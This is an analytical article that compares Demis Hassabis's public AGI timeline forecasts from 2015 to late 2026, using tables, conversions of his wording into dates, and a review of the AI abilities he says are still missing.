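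In another interview that summer, with the Guardian, he returned to the range, saying AGI would come "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that". PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* quotes this and his next remark, that there might be no single moment of arrival and that it "may be a gradual thing". If so, some of the vagueness in his dates reflects the difficulty of saying when AI becomes AGI, rather than uncertainty about how fast it will improve. Two people watching the same progress could reasonably disagree by a year or two.

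Hassabis made his last forecast of 2025 in December, in an interview with Mike Allen of Axios. According to the summary in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he again said AGI was five to ten years away, and he thought it needed one or two more major breakthroughs. The summary isn't a transcript, so it may omit a probability he gave or a leaning towards one end of the range.

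### Do these forecasts agree?

| Date | Setting | His words | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival, reported by Bove | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | about 2026 to 2033 |
| February 2024 | Podcast interview with Patel | "within the next decade" ("AGI-like systems") | by 2034 |
| 23 January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
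| 9 February 2025 | Google event in Paris, CNBC text at NBC Miami | "perhaps 5 years or something away" | about 2030 |
| 17 March 2025 | London briefing, reported by ITPro | "over the next five to ten years" | 2030 to 2035, for movement towards AGI |
| April 2025 | Interview with TIME | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | 2030 to 2035 |
| 3 June 2025 | Video interview, WIRED | "maybe 50% chance" in "the next five to 10 years" | median 2035, or between 2030 and 2035 |
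| July 2025 | Podcast interview with Fridman | "50% chance", "by 2030 let's say" | median 2030 |
| Summer 2025 | Guardian interview, quoted by PC Gamer | "five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that" | 2030 to 2035, nearer 2030 |
| December 2025 | Axios interview, summarized by TeamDay | five to ten years (paraphrase) | end of 2030 to end of 2035 |

Although the numbers differ, nearly all of his 2025 forecasts fit a median somewhere in the early 2030s, with a fair chance of AGI before 2030. These include what he told TIME about a probability distribution, his leaning towards the lower end in the summer, and the WIRED figure, if the 50% refers to a point inside the window. The January forecast fits least well, because "probably" within three to five years means better than even odds by January 2030, and in July he gave only even odds by the middle of that year. The difference is small,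 given that he was speaking in round numbers.

The other reading of the WIRED remark creates a much bigger conflict, because his median would have been 2035 in June and 2030 in July. It is far more likely that he never meant 2035 than that he changed his mind by five years in a few weeks.

"Five to ten years" is still hard to reconcile with a median of 2030. In July 2025 the range began in 2030, so half of his probability would have fallen before it. He may have given general audiences a cautious range and told Fridman what he really thought in a long, technical conversation. Or Fridman's question may have drawn him towards 2030 when his usual estimate was a year or two later. The second explanation assumes less deliberate tailoring of his answers, and the December interview, in which he returned to five to ten years, slightly favours it.

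From May 2023 to December 2025, Hassabis's outer limit for AGI stayed at about ten years, so the implied date moved from 2033 to 2035. That shift is weak evidence that he was becoming more pessimistic while AI was improving quickly, because "within a decade" is a round figure and he was surely not recalculating it each time. He became more willing to commit to a date around 2030, even though the range he gave most often did not get shorter. In 2023 he said AGI "could" come within a decade, in 2024 he said it wouldn't surprise him, and by July 2025 he was giving it even odds within five years.

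## How did his forecast shorten in 2026?

At the start of 2026, Hassabis was still forecasting AGI in five to ten years, as he had at the end of 2025. By May he was predicting it for 2030, give or take a year, and by October he was saying two to three years. The nine months that had passed account for little of this change. Most of the press noticed it in October, but his public forecast had already shortened considerably by May.

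### January and February: "five to 10 years"

In January 2026, Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis on stage at Davos. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) dates the conversation to the week before 29 January. Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman wished everyone could agree that the field had "whooshed by AGI" and was moving on to superintelligence, and asked whether Hassabis agreed.

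"Absolutely not," Hassabis said in the full exchange, which Kantrowitz published in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain" and kept to his own demanding definition. He said today's systems were "nowhere near that". He then added "physical intelligence", the control that elite athletes have over their bodies, and said, "And I think we're five to 10 years away from that."

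Taken literally, this means 2031 to 2036. But "that" included athletic skill, which his usual definition of AGI leaves out, so he might have named an earlier date for cognitive abilities alone. He was also arguing against a rival who wanted to declare the race over, which gave him a reason to stress how much work remained.

Later in the same conversation, he seemed to suggest a much shorter timeline. When Kantrowitz asked whether the AI business might collapse, Hassabis replied that AI would clearly be the most transformative technology in history, with "maybe a question mark about timelines". He added, "Is it two years or five years? Either way, it's very soon." He didn't say what would arrive in two or five years. If he meant AGI, this forecast overlapped with his earlier one only at five years. He may just have used small numbers to show that the exact date mattered little to a business.

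The press reported the longer figure. Under its headline, heise online wrote "in five to ten years at the earliest". Hassabis had not said "at the earliest", and adding it turned his range into a lower limit.

In February he spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, where press reports gave his forecast as five to eight years, or 2031 to 2034. That keeps the near end of the Davos range and cuts two years from the far end. Frontier Voices, a website with an AI-generated profile of him, says he told the same summit that the project was basically on track for around 2030. The two accounts are fairly close, because five years from February 2026 is early 2031. Neither is a transcript, and a two-year difference at the far end of a spoken range is too small to count as an update by itself.

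### April: "a very good chance"

In April, Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast 20VC, asked Hassabis how close AGI was. According to the transcript at Versolexis, Hassabis said he had "a probability distribution around the timings" but that there was "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years". He didn't give a lower limit.

This sounds more confident than what he had told Lex Fridman in July 2025, when he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. Some of the extra confidence comes from the later deadline, since five years from April 2026 runs to April 2031. Suppose, for illustration, that his forecast was a bell curve centred on July 2030 with a standard deviation of two years. The deadline then falls nine months after the centre, and the chance of AGI by then is

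Φ(0.75 / 2) ≈ 0.65

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. So without changing his mind at all he could have gone from 50% to about 65%. Whether 65% is "a very good chance" is a matter of taste. If he meant 80% or more, he had become somewhat more optimistic since the previous summer.

Stebbings asked, "Is that closer than you thought? Has that changed over time?" Hassabis answered, "Not really," and explained that he and his co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying, "I think we're pretty much on track," and describes his assessment as unchanged since 2010. That description is hard to reconcile with his 2015 forecast of "many decades away," but it fits what he had been saying since the summer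 of 2025.

He also told Stebbings that "in most areas we are ahead of where I thought we would be", according to another transcript of the episode. His examples were video models and interactive world models, which generate an environment that a user can move around in. In the same answer he named continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, as one of the "big things missing". Progress in most areas could run ahead of his expectations without bringing his date forward, because AGI in his sense needs every ability at once, and continual learning might come last.

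### May: 2030, "plus or minus a year"

In the week of 18 May, Hassabis closed Google I/O, the company's developer conference, with his line about the "foothills of the singularity", which included no date. A few days later, he said he had imagined people looking back, perhaps in ten years, and realizing they had been standing in those foothills.

Using the word "singularity" was new for him. In January, four months earlier, he had called Elon Musk's talk of the singularity "very premature" in a Bloomberg interview at Davos, summarized by Stellar Moments. The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, since "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead. But in May he brought up the word himself, in front of a large audience, rather than responding to someone else's use of it.

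In a conversation at Stanford that same week, he told the university's president, Jonathan Levin, that by the singularity he had meant the era "in and around when the advent of AGI happens". He thought AGI was "only a few years away", and then gave a date that the transcript from McDowell (2026) of Stanford's business school prints as "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". An automated system produced the transcript, and "20, 30" is evidently the year 2030. Twenty or thirty years would contradict "only a few years away", and a one-year margin would be oddly precise for so long a wait.

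This is probably the most precise forecast he has made. It names a calendar year, with a margin of one year, where his usual ranges covered two to five. He probably did not mean to rule out AGI in 2033, since he put "maybe" in front of the date and complained in the same talk that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements about AI.

He also gave Levin a reason for sounding more urgent. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using other software, had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year, he said, and "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" were already happening. He was describing a change in his expectations, but he used it to explain why he chose the word "singularity" and did not explicitly connect it to his forecast year for AGI.

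In an interview published on 26 May, Hassabis predicted that AGI could arrive in four years "or even sooner", Axios reported. He attributed this to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. This was a small update, from 2030 towards a possible 2029, about a month after he had told Stebbings that his view had not really changed.

### June to August: no numbers

Over the summer his language became more urgent but no more exact. In a June interview at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, asked him whether the path to AGI ran through text-based models that write software. Hassabis began with the risks, and remarked in passing that "as we get closer to AGI" he thought "we're on the cusp of that now".

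The AI Corner newsletter's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* attributes its figure to the Semafor interview, but the page that carries the transcript, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), doesn't support it. The page's summary of the whole conversation uses "on the cusp" for AGI and gives no number of years. The page does include "two to three years", but in Hassabis's answer to a question from Albergotti about virtual worlds. He thought AI might be able to generate one as rich as his 2003 game *Republic: The Revolution* in that time. He also said that biological, nuclear and other risks might arrive "in the next couple of years".

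The summary may have left out a remark about AGI, so the newsletter could still be right. The newsletter's figure matches the "two years or five years" from Davos, which Hassabis may have repeated. Its writer may also have combined numbers about different subjects. Either way, the evidence for "2 to 5 years" is too weak to count it among his forecasts.

In July he published an essay on X calling for new safeguards, including a standards body for advanced AI. He wrote that AGI was "only a few short years away". TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quoted another phrase in its headline, the "precious window before AGI arrives". The essay matters because he could choose his words carefully in writing, whereas most of his other forecasts were spoken. But he had already told the Stanford audience that AGI was "only a few years away" while also mentioning 2030.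 The essay added only the word "short", so it doesn't imply an earlier date.

On 5 August, when he gave up running Google DeepMind, he said that AGI was "close at hand" after a lifetime of work towards it. ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) quotes him as wanting "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He gave the nearness of AGI as part of his reason for changing jobs, which suggests that he expected it sooner than five to ten years away.

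It is partly an accident of order that Hassabis's phrases "on the cusp", "a few short years" and "close at hand" seem to place AGI steadily nearer. He used "on the cusp" first, though it is arguably the strongest of the three. All three phrases are compatible with AGI arriving in either 2028 or 2030.

### October: "I'm updating nearer and nearer"

Hassabis shortened his forecast again in the autumn. In an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal, he said he expected AGI in two to three years, which means between October 2028 and October 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The interview was for a profile marking his award as technology innovator of the year from the newspaper's magazine. Other outlets were reporting it by 21 October, when Hunt (2026) repeated its main quotations in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*.

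Some retellings made this forecast sound more certain. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a piece for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, opens with a statement in quotation marks that AGI will fully arrive within two to three years. The English-language reports don't include this statement, and it reads like the writer's summary of the forecast presented as a quotation.

In April, Stebbings asked Hassabis whether his view had changed over time, and he said, "Not really." Six months later he described a change that was still under way. He seems to have been talking about different periods. In April he was comparing the present with DeepMind's founding prediction in 2010. "Nearer and nearer" more naturally describes the few months before he said it, and his remarks to Axios in May show that he had started moving his date by then. So he could have been sincere both times, if he held roughly to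 2030 until the spring and then began to bring it forward.

The numbers in his two forecasts conflict less than his words do. If a "very good chance" by April 2031 means 80%, it is consistent with a median anywhere from the middle of 2028 to late 2030, and the October window falls inside that span. The two intervals alone therefore don't establish that he changed his mind. His own statement that he was updating is the best evidence that he did.

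The coverage gives no clear reason for the latest change. Hunt called it an open question which technical progress had led to it. 澎湃新闻 wrote that the forecast rested partly on Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned its first human trials. But it quotes nothing from Hassabis that makes this connection, and the explanation is weak because investors' money and a list of candidate drugs are little evidence of whether a machine can match the whole human mind.

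At an AI summit in Dublin in mid-October, he also warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raised their standards, according to a report relayed by Kanchwala. In June he had spoken of biological and nuclear risks in "the next couple of years". Those are different events, but his timescale for serious trouble hardly changed between June and October, so his shorter AGI forecast probably didn't just reflect a generally more anxious mood.

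The Journal interview appears to be his latest public forecast as of early December 2026.

### Which forecast did October replace?

Most reports said that Hassabis had replaced "three to five years" with "two to three", but his other statements from 2026 don't include the phrase "three to five years".

| Date in 2026 | Setting | His words | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Davos interview with Kantrowitz | "five to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036, physical skills included |
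| February | India AI Impact Summit, press reports | five to eight years (paraphrase) | 2031 to 2034 |
| April | 20VC podcast, Versolexis | "a very good chance" within "the next 5 years" | probably by April 2031 |
| Week of 18 May | Stanford conversation, McDowell | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| 26 May | Interview with Axios | around 2030, possibly 2029 (paraphrase) | 2029 or 2030 |
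| June | Semafor interview at Cannes | "on the cusp" | none |
| July | Essay on X | "only a few short years away" | none |
| 5 August | Statement on changing posts, ANI | "close at hand" | none |
| October | Wall Street Journal interview, reported by Kanchwala | two to three years (paraphrase) | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The "three to five" figure probably comes from the Stanford talk, since 2029 to 2031 is roughly three to five years from May 2026. 澎湃新闻 reports his Stanford forecast as three to five years with a margin of no more than one year. This seems to count the margin twice, because the three-to-five-year range already includes a one-year margin around 2030. Read literally, the reported forecast would cover 2028 to 2032. 澎湃新闻 also dates the talk to June, two months after the podcast. Stanford published the recording on 18 June, but Levin mentions that the "foothills" remark had been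 in the news "this week", so the conversation took place in May.

Kanchwala attributes "three to five" to the Journal's own profile, so Hassabis may have given the figure himself when Cohen asked what he used to think. He had used the phrase before, in January 2025. Hunt, 程, 澎湃新闻 and Internetua's Ukrainian account, *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), repeat the figure, but they were all covering the same interview, so their agreement counts as one piece of evidence.

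Reports disagree about when he held the earlier view. 程 writes that Hassabis had long insisted on five to ten years and shortened this to three to five at the start of 2026. That can't be quite right, because he was saying five to ten years at Davos at the start of 2026. Hunt places the earlier view "earlier this year", and Internetua writes only "earlier". Kanchwala notes that other outlets start from his remarks in Davos or India instead.

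Each of these baselines is a real forecast or a fair conversion of one, but the size of the October change depends heavily on which is used. Compared with Davos, he had cut his forecast by more than half in nine months. But the Davos figure included athletic robots, and he gave it while arguing that his rivals were exaggerating. The May forecast is a better baseline because it is recent, specifies a year and came in answer to a friendly question about what he meant. Its range overlaps with October's for most of 2029, which suggests he moved his date by about a year.

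## Was 2030 his date all along?

Hassabis says his date has hardly moved. By his account, DeepMind set out in 2010 to build AGI in about 20 years and has kept to that schedule. He told WIRED in June 2025 that the company was "dead on track". In April 2026 he told Harry Stebbings that "we predicted around 20 years it would take from when we started out" and that DeepMind was "pretty much on track".

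Hodson gives DeepMind's official founding date as 15 November 2010, so the 20 years end in November 2030. If Hassabis has expected AGI around then from the start, his forecasts shortened mainly because time passed, and "decades" in 2016 was just loose wording.

Hassabis traces the prediction to his co-founder Shane Legg, who used to blog about his forecasts, which he based on projections of computing power and progress in algorithms. Legg's median forecast has long been 2028, according to Fortune (2025), and he had posted it on his blog by the end of 2011.

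Those posts are good evidence of what Legg thought but weaker evidence about Hassabis, who told Hannah Fry in 2022 that he wasn't as methodical as Legg about writing predictions down and checking them. When he says "we predicted", he is relying on his memory of conversations from more than fifteen years earlier. His remarks about being on track also come from February 2024 and later, when 2030 had become a common forecast among heads of AI laboratories.

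### The roadmap of 2015

The best support for his claim comes from July 2015, when WIRED's British edition reported that DeepMind had a "20-year roadmap". The report came more than seven years before ChatGPT, so Hassabis didn't make up the plan after ChatGPT's release to improve his record.

The phrase alone doesn't give an end date, because 20 years could run from DeepMind's founding to 2030 or from the article to 2035. It also doesn't show how likely Hassabis thought the company was to finish on time.

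The rest of the article casts doubt on 2030 as a forecast. In it, Hassabis said a machine that could write a novel, which an AGI could do, was "many decades away". Either the roadmap ended at something less than AGI as he now defines it, or he didn't expect DeepMind to complete it on schedule.

His statements over the following months are also hard to reconcile with the plan. In October 2015, when the plan had fifteen years left, he told his friend Dario De Toffoli that "the full thing" was "many decades away". In February 2016, he told the Observer that human-level AI was "still decades away".

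The mismatch lasted until at least March 2022, when Fry asked Hassabis on his own company's podcast to bet on a date. He said "the next decade or two", although the plan had less than nine years left to run. He had nobody to reassure there, and if he had thought he was on course for 2030, he could have said "by the end of the decade".

### What he remembers of the early years

When Hassabis describes DeepMind's beginnings, he usually mentions an ambition but no deadline. At Stanford in May 2026, according to McDowell's transcript, he recalled pitching British venture capitalists a business plan that was "literally step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else", with no year given for either step. 澎湃新闻 reports that he repeated the two steps to The Wall Street Journal in October.

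He also remembers serious doubts. DeepMind's Atari program started with Pong, the simplest of the games. The program lost every game 21–0 for what felt like six months, though he thinks it may have been two. The company had raised only a couple of million dollars and was running out of money. "Maybe we're 20 years too early," he remembers thinking. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

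If DeepMind had been 20 years too early, a 20-year plan would have ended in about 2050. Hassabis was describing a low moment that passed, but his account shows that, at least for a while, he wasn't counting on 2030.

Later in the Stanford talk, he said that he and his colleagues had been "planning for success" although it "seemed very improbable back 15, 20 years ago". That range, 2006 to 2011, includes the founding. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said that he and Legg "really believed that it would be possible" to create AGI, though it "seemed like a fanciful idea". He could have believed AGI was possible and still doubted that it would arrive within 20 years. But he may have meant only that AGI seemed improbable and fanciful to everyone else, as it certainly did in 2010, in which case neither remark is evidence of the odds he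 gave it himself.

The remark hardest to reconcile with his claim dates from October 2024, when he told Axios, a few weeks after winning the Nobel Prize, "Obviously I didn't know it could be done in my lifetime." He was 34 when DeepMind began and will be 54 in November 2030. If he was talking about 2010, the remark conflicts with the plan, because a 34-year-old who expects something to happen within 20 years also expects to live to see it.

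Hassabis was probably talking about a time before DeepMind's founding, perhaps his teens. He had just said that he had been thinking about AI "for decades", and the next sentence in the article begins, "Even 15 years ago when we started DeepMind". The word "even" suggests that he was only then moving on to the founding. Axios left something out between the two sentences, though, so we can't be sure from the article. The remark also doesn't prove that he expected to die first. He said only that he didn't *know* it could be done, which is true of almost anyone with a 20-year forecast.

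### What he may have expected in private

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*, is the obvious place to look for a private forecast. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow, and also interviewed Hassabis's rivals, his business partners and an estranged co-founder.

Neither UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine* nor *Book review*, a long discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong, mentions a date that Hassabis gave his backers. Hodson, who interviewed 25 people, including investors and current and former employees, doesn't mention one either. The UX Magazine piece includes an extract that quotes DeepMind's founding business plan, but the quoted passage is about method. It lists the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among several "mistaken yet highly influential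 hypotheses". According to *Book review*, Peter Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have, and by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

Even a date Hassabis gave privately in 2010 would need to be treated with caution, because he was raising money from Thiel, who was impatient for the singularity, and an early date would have helped the pitch. A note he wrote for himself or for Legg would be much better evidence, and one may yet turn up in an investor's files or a court exhibit.

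Hassabis's business dealings give indirect evidence of when he expected AGI. Hodson reports that before the 2014 sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior barristers had drafted. It gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, and a source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. People don't usually arrange such a contract for something they expect to be generations away. But AGI would matter so much that even a one-in-ten chance of it by 2030 could have justified the contract.

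Hassabis also told Fortune that he had warned Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that DeepMind might be Google's most important acquisition ever. He was the seller, so this claim shouldn't carry much weight.

### The plan and the route

Another remark Hassabis made at Stanford is harder to reconcile with a plan that has run to schedule. He told Jonathan Levin that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best scientists checking one another's work. He accepted that AGI would then arrive "maybe 10 years later". He gave 2030 as his date in the same talk, so the careful route would have produced AGI in about 2040.

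He described the careful route as his original vision. If the 20-year prediction assumed that route, the research has turned out to need about 30 years, and commercial competition has cut ten years from it. DeepMind would be on schedule only because two large errors cancelled out. If the prediction assumed a race, it's odd that he describes the race as a departure from what he wanted. "Maybe 10 years" was an offhand figure and may be wrong by a lot, but he can't easily hold both that competition brought AGI forward by a decade and that it is coming when he always thought it would.

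He told Levin that the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years had been how well transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, worked for language. The founding business plan had dismissed language as a route to intelligence. So "on track" can be true of the date but is not a good description of how the field got there.

### Why he said "decades"

One explanation is that he was speaking loosely. Fourteen years and nine months is about a decade and a half, and people do round that up to "decades". There is even a sense in which the word could have been accurate. Suppose that in February 2016 he gave AGI even odds of arriving by November 2030, and that the chance was the same in every year that it had not yet come. The average wait is then

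14.75 / ln 2 ≈ 21.3 years

which is longer than the median wait of 14.75 years because AGI might arrive very late. He could have had 2030 as his median and honestly told the Observer that AGI was about two decades off.

This doesn't work for "many decades", which he said twice in the autumn of 2015. If that means at least 30 years, the same assumption gives it a probability of

0.5^(30/15.1) ≈ 0.25

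so he would have been telling De Toffoli as plain fact something he thought had one chance in four of being true.

Alternatively, he was more cautious in public than in private. Hodson writes that DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare people with the prospect of AGI, and Hassabis mostly said "decades" when he was reassuring someone. The three founders' 2015 essay for Edge also supports this. They wrote that human-level AI would take "a generation of talented researchers", a longer timescale than Legg's own median forecast of 2028, which was thirteen years away and already online.

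But Legg's blog also shows that DeepMind wasn't keeping an early date secret. Hassabis kept telling audiences that they should start debating AGI now, even though it was decades away. If he privately expected it within fifteen years, he was leaving out his best argument for starting that debate. Caution also doesn't explain what he said to Fry in 2022.

The explanation that fits the most evidence is that 2030 was a target. A company can have a 20-year roadmap while its founder suspects that the work will take 40 years, and research projects often overrun. In 2025 he told Levy that DeepMind was "dead on track" and immediately gave AGI a "maybe 50% chance" of arriving within a period that ran to 2035, so he doesn't use "on track" to mean that AGI will probably arrive on time.

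Loose speech and public caution probably made Hassabis's "decades" sound longer than he meant. But 2030 looks like DeepMind's target from early on, and his own forecast only from some point between March 2022, when he was still saying "the next decade or two", and July 2025, when he gave it even odds. The main evidence against this is his use of the word "predicted" in 2026. He may well be remembering Legg's forecast and the company's target as one thing, which would be easy to do after fifteen years in which both pointed to roughly the same date.

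### The dates compared

The table below converts his forecasts into calendar dates to show how far they moved. "Decades" means at least 20 years, and "a few years" means three. The midpoint is the middle of his range, and the last column gives the time left until November 2030.

Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* confirms that his Stanford forecast was for 2030. The summer 2026 entry comes from The AI Corner, which reports that he gave AGI roughly 50% odds by 2030 in an interview with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The newsletter mentions his new posts, so it came out after 5 August, though he may have recorded the interview earlier. Its figure deserves less weight than the others because the same newsletter credited him with "2 to 5 years" on thin evidence.

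| Date of forecast | Stated interval | Implied date | Midpoint | Left in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | at least 20 years | February 2036 or later | none | 14 years 9 months |
| March 2022 | within 10 or 20 years | by March 2032 or March 2042 | none | 8 years 8 months |
| May 2023 | 3 to 10 years | May 2026 to May 2033 | November 2029 | 7 years 6 months |
| February 2024 | within 10 years | by February 2034 | none | 6 years 9 months |
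| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 | 5 years 10 months |
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | March 2030 to March 2035 | September 2032 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2025 | 50% within 5 years | median July 2030 | none | 5 years 4 months |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | December 2030 to December 2035 | June 2033 | 4 years 11 months |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years, physical skills included | January 2031 to January 2036 | July 2033 | 4 years 10 months |
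| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | February 2031 to February 2034 | August 2032 | 4 years 9 months |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within 5 years | probably by April 2031 | none | 4 years 7 months |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 | 4 years 6 months |
| Summer 2026 | 50% by 2030 | median about 2030 | none | a little over 4 years |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 | 4 years 1 month |

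From May 2023 onwards, his range always includes November 2030 or comes within thirteen months of it. He would expect this if he had been on track throughout, but it isn't a strict test, because several of the ranges span five years or more. His February 2016 forecast misses November 2030 by more than five years.

### If "decades" means 15 years, or 30

In February 2016 Hassabis said AGI was "decades" away, which means 2036 or later if "decades" means at least 20 years. In May 2023 he said it could come within a decade, so by May 2033. On a literal reading, his forecast had moved earlier by at least two years and nine months.

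Hassabis hedged the 2023 forecast with "could" and "maybe", so it shows only that he had come to think an early arrival was possible. This is a smaller change than coming to think it likely.

The result depends heavily on what he meant by "decades".

| Meaning of "decades" | Earliest date implied in February 2016 | Compared with the plan's end, November 2030 | Compared with the latest date given in May 2023 | Compared with the latest date given in October 2026 |
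|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 15 years | February 2031 | 3 months later | 2 years 3 months earlier, so the forecasts overlap | 1 year 4 months later |
| at least 20 years | February 2036 | 5 years 3 months later | 2 years 9 months later | 6 years 4 months later |
| at least 30 years | February 2046 | 15 years 3 months later | 12 years 9 months later | 16 years 4 months later |

If the Observer remark meant 15 years, it put AGI only three months from the end of the plan. His claim then looks much better, and he may not have changed his mind at all between 2016 and 2023. If it meant 30 years, the claim cannot be an accurate description of what he expected.

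The plural "decades" ordinarily means at least 20 years, and 15 is about as low as anyone could stretch it. Even at 15, the forecast of October 2026 is more than a year earlier than any date he allowed in 2016. His public date therefore moved earlier over the ten years on all three meanings. The size of the change is uncertain, with a minimum of anywhere from sixteen months to more than sixteen years, depending on the reading.

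### "Five to ten years", again and again

In March 2025, December 2025 and January 2026, Hassabis said AGI was "five to ten years" away. Repeating the same range moved its near end from March 2030 to January 2031 and its midpoint from September 2032 to July 2033, though he gave no sign of having become more pessimistic.

The dates implied by the phrase also moved later than the plan. In March 2025, the plan's finish date of November 2030 was well within his range. By January 2026, the range started two months after that date, so taken literally, his forecast meant that DeepMind would miss its target. Three months later, he told Stebbings that it was pretty much on track.

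It seems best to treat the repeated phrase as a habit and to read nothing into the ten-month slide, or into small changes in the other direction. 澎湃新闻 presents 2026 as a countdown from "within five years" in April to "three to five" at Stanford and "two to three" in October. The first step hardly changes the date, because five years from April 2026 and the far end of the Stanford range both fall in 2031, so nearly all of the movement came after Stanford.

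### March 2025 to October 2026

In March 2025, the midpoint of Hassabis's stated range was seven and a half years away, in September 2032. In October 2026, it was two and a half years away, in April 2029. Nineteen months of that five-year drop came from time passing, and the other three years and five months came from him moving his forecast earlier.

The midpoint of Hassabis's forecast range moved two years earlier for every year that passed, mostly because he stopped mentioning the later dates. The near end moved by only seventeen months, from March 2030 to October 2028, while the far end moved by five years and five months, from March 2035 to October 2029. The range narrowed from five years to one, so the shift in the midpoint reflects both an earlier date and the greater confidence he was expressing.

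The midpoint of the March range was probably later than he actually expected. He told the Guardian that summer that AGI might come at "the lower end" of five to ten years, and in July he told Lex Fridman that there was an even chance by 2030. The move to April 2029 is fifteen months if measured from a median of July 2030, and about the same if measured from the Stanford forecast of May 2026.

Hassabis's forecast appears to have changed dramatically when measured from March 2025, but much less when measured from earlier dates. In January 2025, he told Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away", which gives a midpoint of January 2029. The midpoint of his October 2026 forecast is three months later than that. It is only seven months earlier than the midpoint of his May 2023 forecast, when he said "just a few years, maybe within a decade".

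The most defensible estimate is that Hassabis's forecast has moved by a bit more than a year since the summer of 2025. This estimate starts from the two occasions on which he named 2030 itself, rather than from the midpoint of a stock phrase. The report of his interview with Wendy Hall, if accurate, suggests that he still gave 2030 even odds in the summer of 2026 and moved his date only shortly before he spoke to the Journal. But "by 2030" can mean before the year begins, which would put his median at the end of 2029 and mean that his forecast barely changed in October.

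The forecast that Kanchwala and others reported in October puts AGI between October 2028 and October 2029. That is about 18 or 19 years after DeepMind's founding, one to two years ahead of the 20-year plan. Hassabis could still say he was pretty much on track, since the plan was for "around 20 years", but 2030 is now outside the range he gives.

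## What technical reasons does he give, and has his target moved?

For ten years Hassabis has told interviewers what AI systems still can't do, and his lists of missing abilities have changed much less than his predicted date for AGI. We can check his forecasts against these lists because, if he changed his mind about the date in 2026, he should have had a reason, such as a missing ability that arrived sooner than he expected.

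### What he said was missing

In 2015 and 2016, Hassabis named memory, planning and transfer as abilities AI still needed. Memory lets a system use what it encountered earlier, and planning means choosing steps towards a distant goal. Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do another. DeepMind's Atari program couldn't transfer what it learned, so it had to learn each game from scratch.

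By January 2025 he no longer listed transfer among the missing abilities, presumably because a single chatbot could by then write code, translate and summarise. He told Alex Kantrowitz that systems still lacked "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory". Reasoning means working through a problem step by step, and hierarchical planning means splitting a large goal into smaller ones and planning each. He also wanted consistency across tasks and the ability to invent a scientific hypothesis.

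A year later at Davos, he told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them in continual learning, memory, long-term planning and the context window, the material a model can consider at once. A model treats everything in its window the same way, which heise online calls inefficient and expensive, whereas the brain keeps what matters and discards the rest. His example of long-term planning was a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. He thought a system would need a world model, an internal picture of how things behave and what causes what, before it could plan like that.

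He described continual learning as unsolved. A chatbot can look something up, but its underlying model stays the same afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaZero had kept learning from its own games. He hoped to combine that method with large language models, but he said "that technique has not been cracked yet" and he didn't know whether it would work outside games.

In April 2026 his list was almost the same. According to The Decoder, he named continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and consistency, and called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they were so uneven. In October, according to Internetua, he said AGI would think consistently and offer original ideas, unlike today's models.

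| Ability | 2015–16 | January 2025 | January to April 2026 | October 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between tasks | missing | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Memory | missing | missing | missing | not listed |
| Planning | missing | missing | missing | not listed |
| Reasoning | not listed | missing | long-term reasoning missing | not listed |
| Consistency | not listed | missing | missing | missing |
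| Continual learning | not listed | not listed | missing | not listed |
| Original ideas | not listed | missing | missing | missing |

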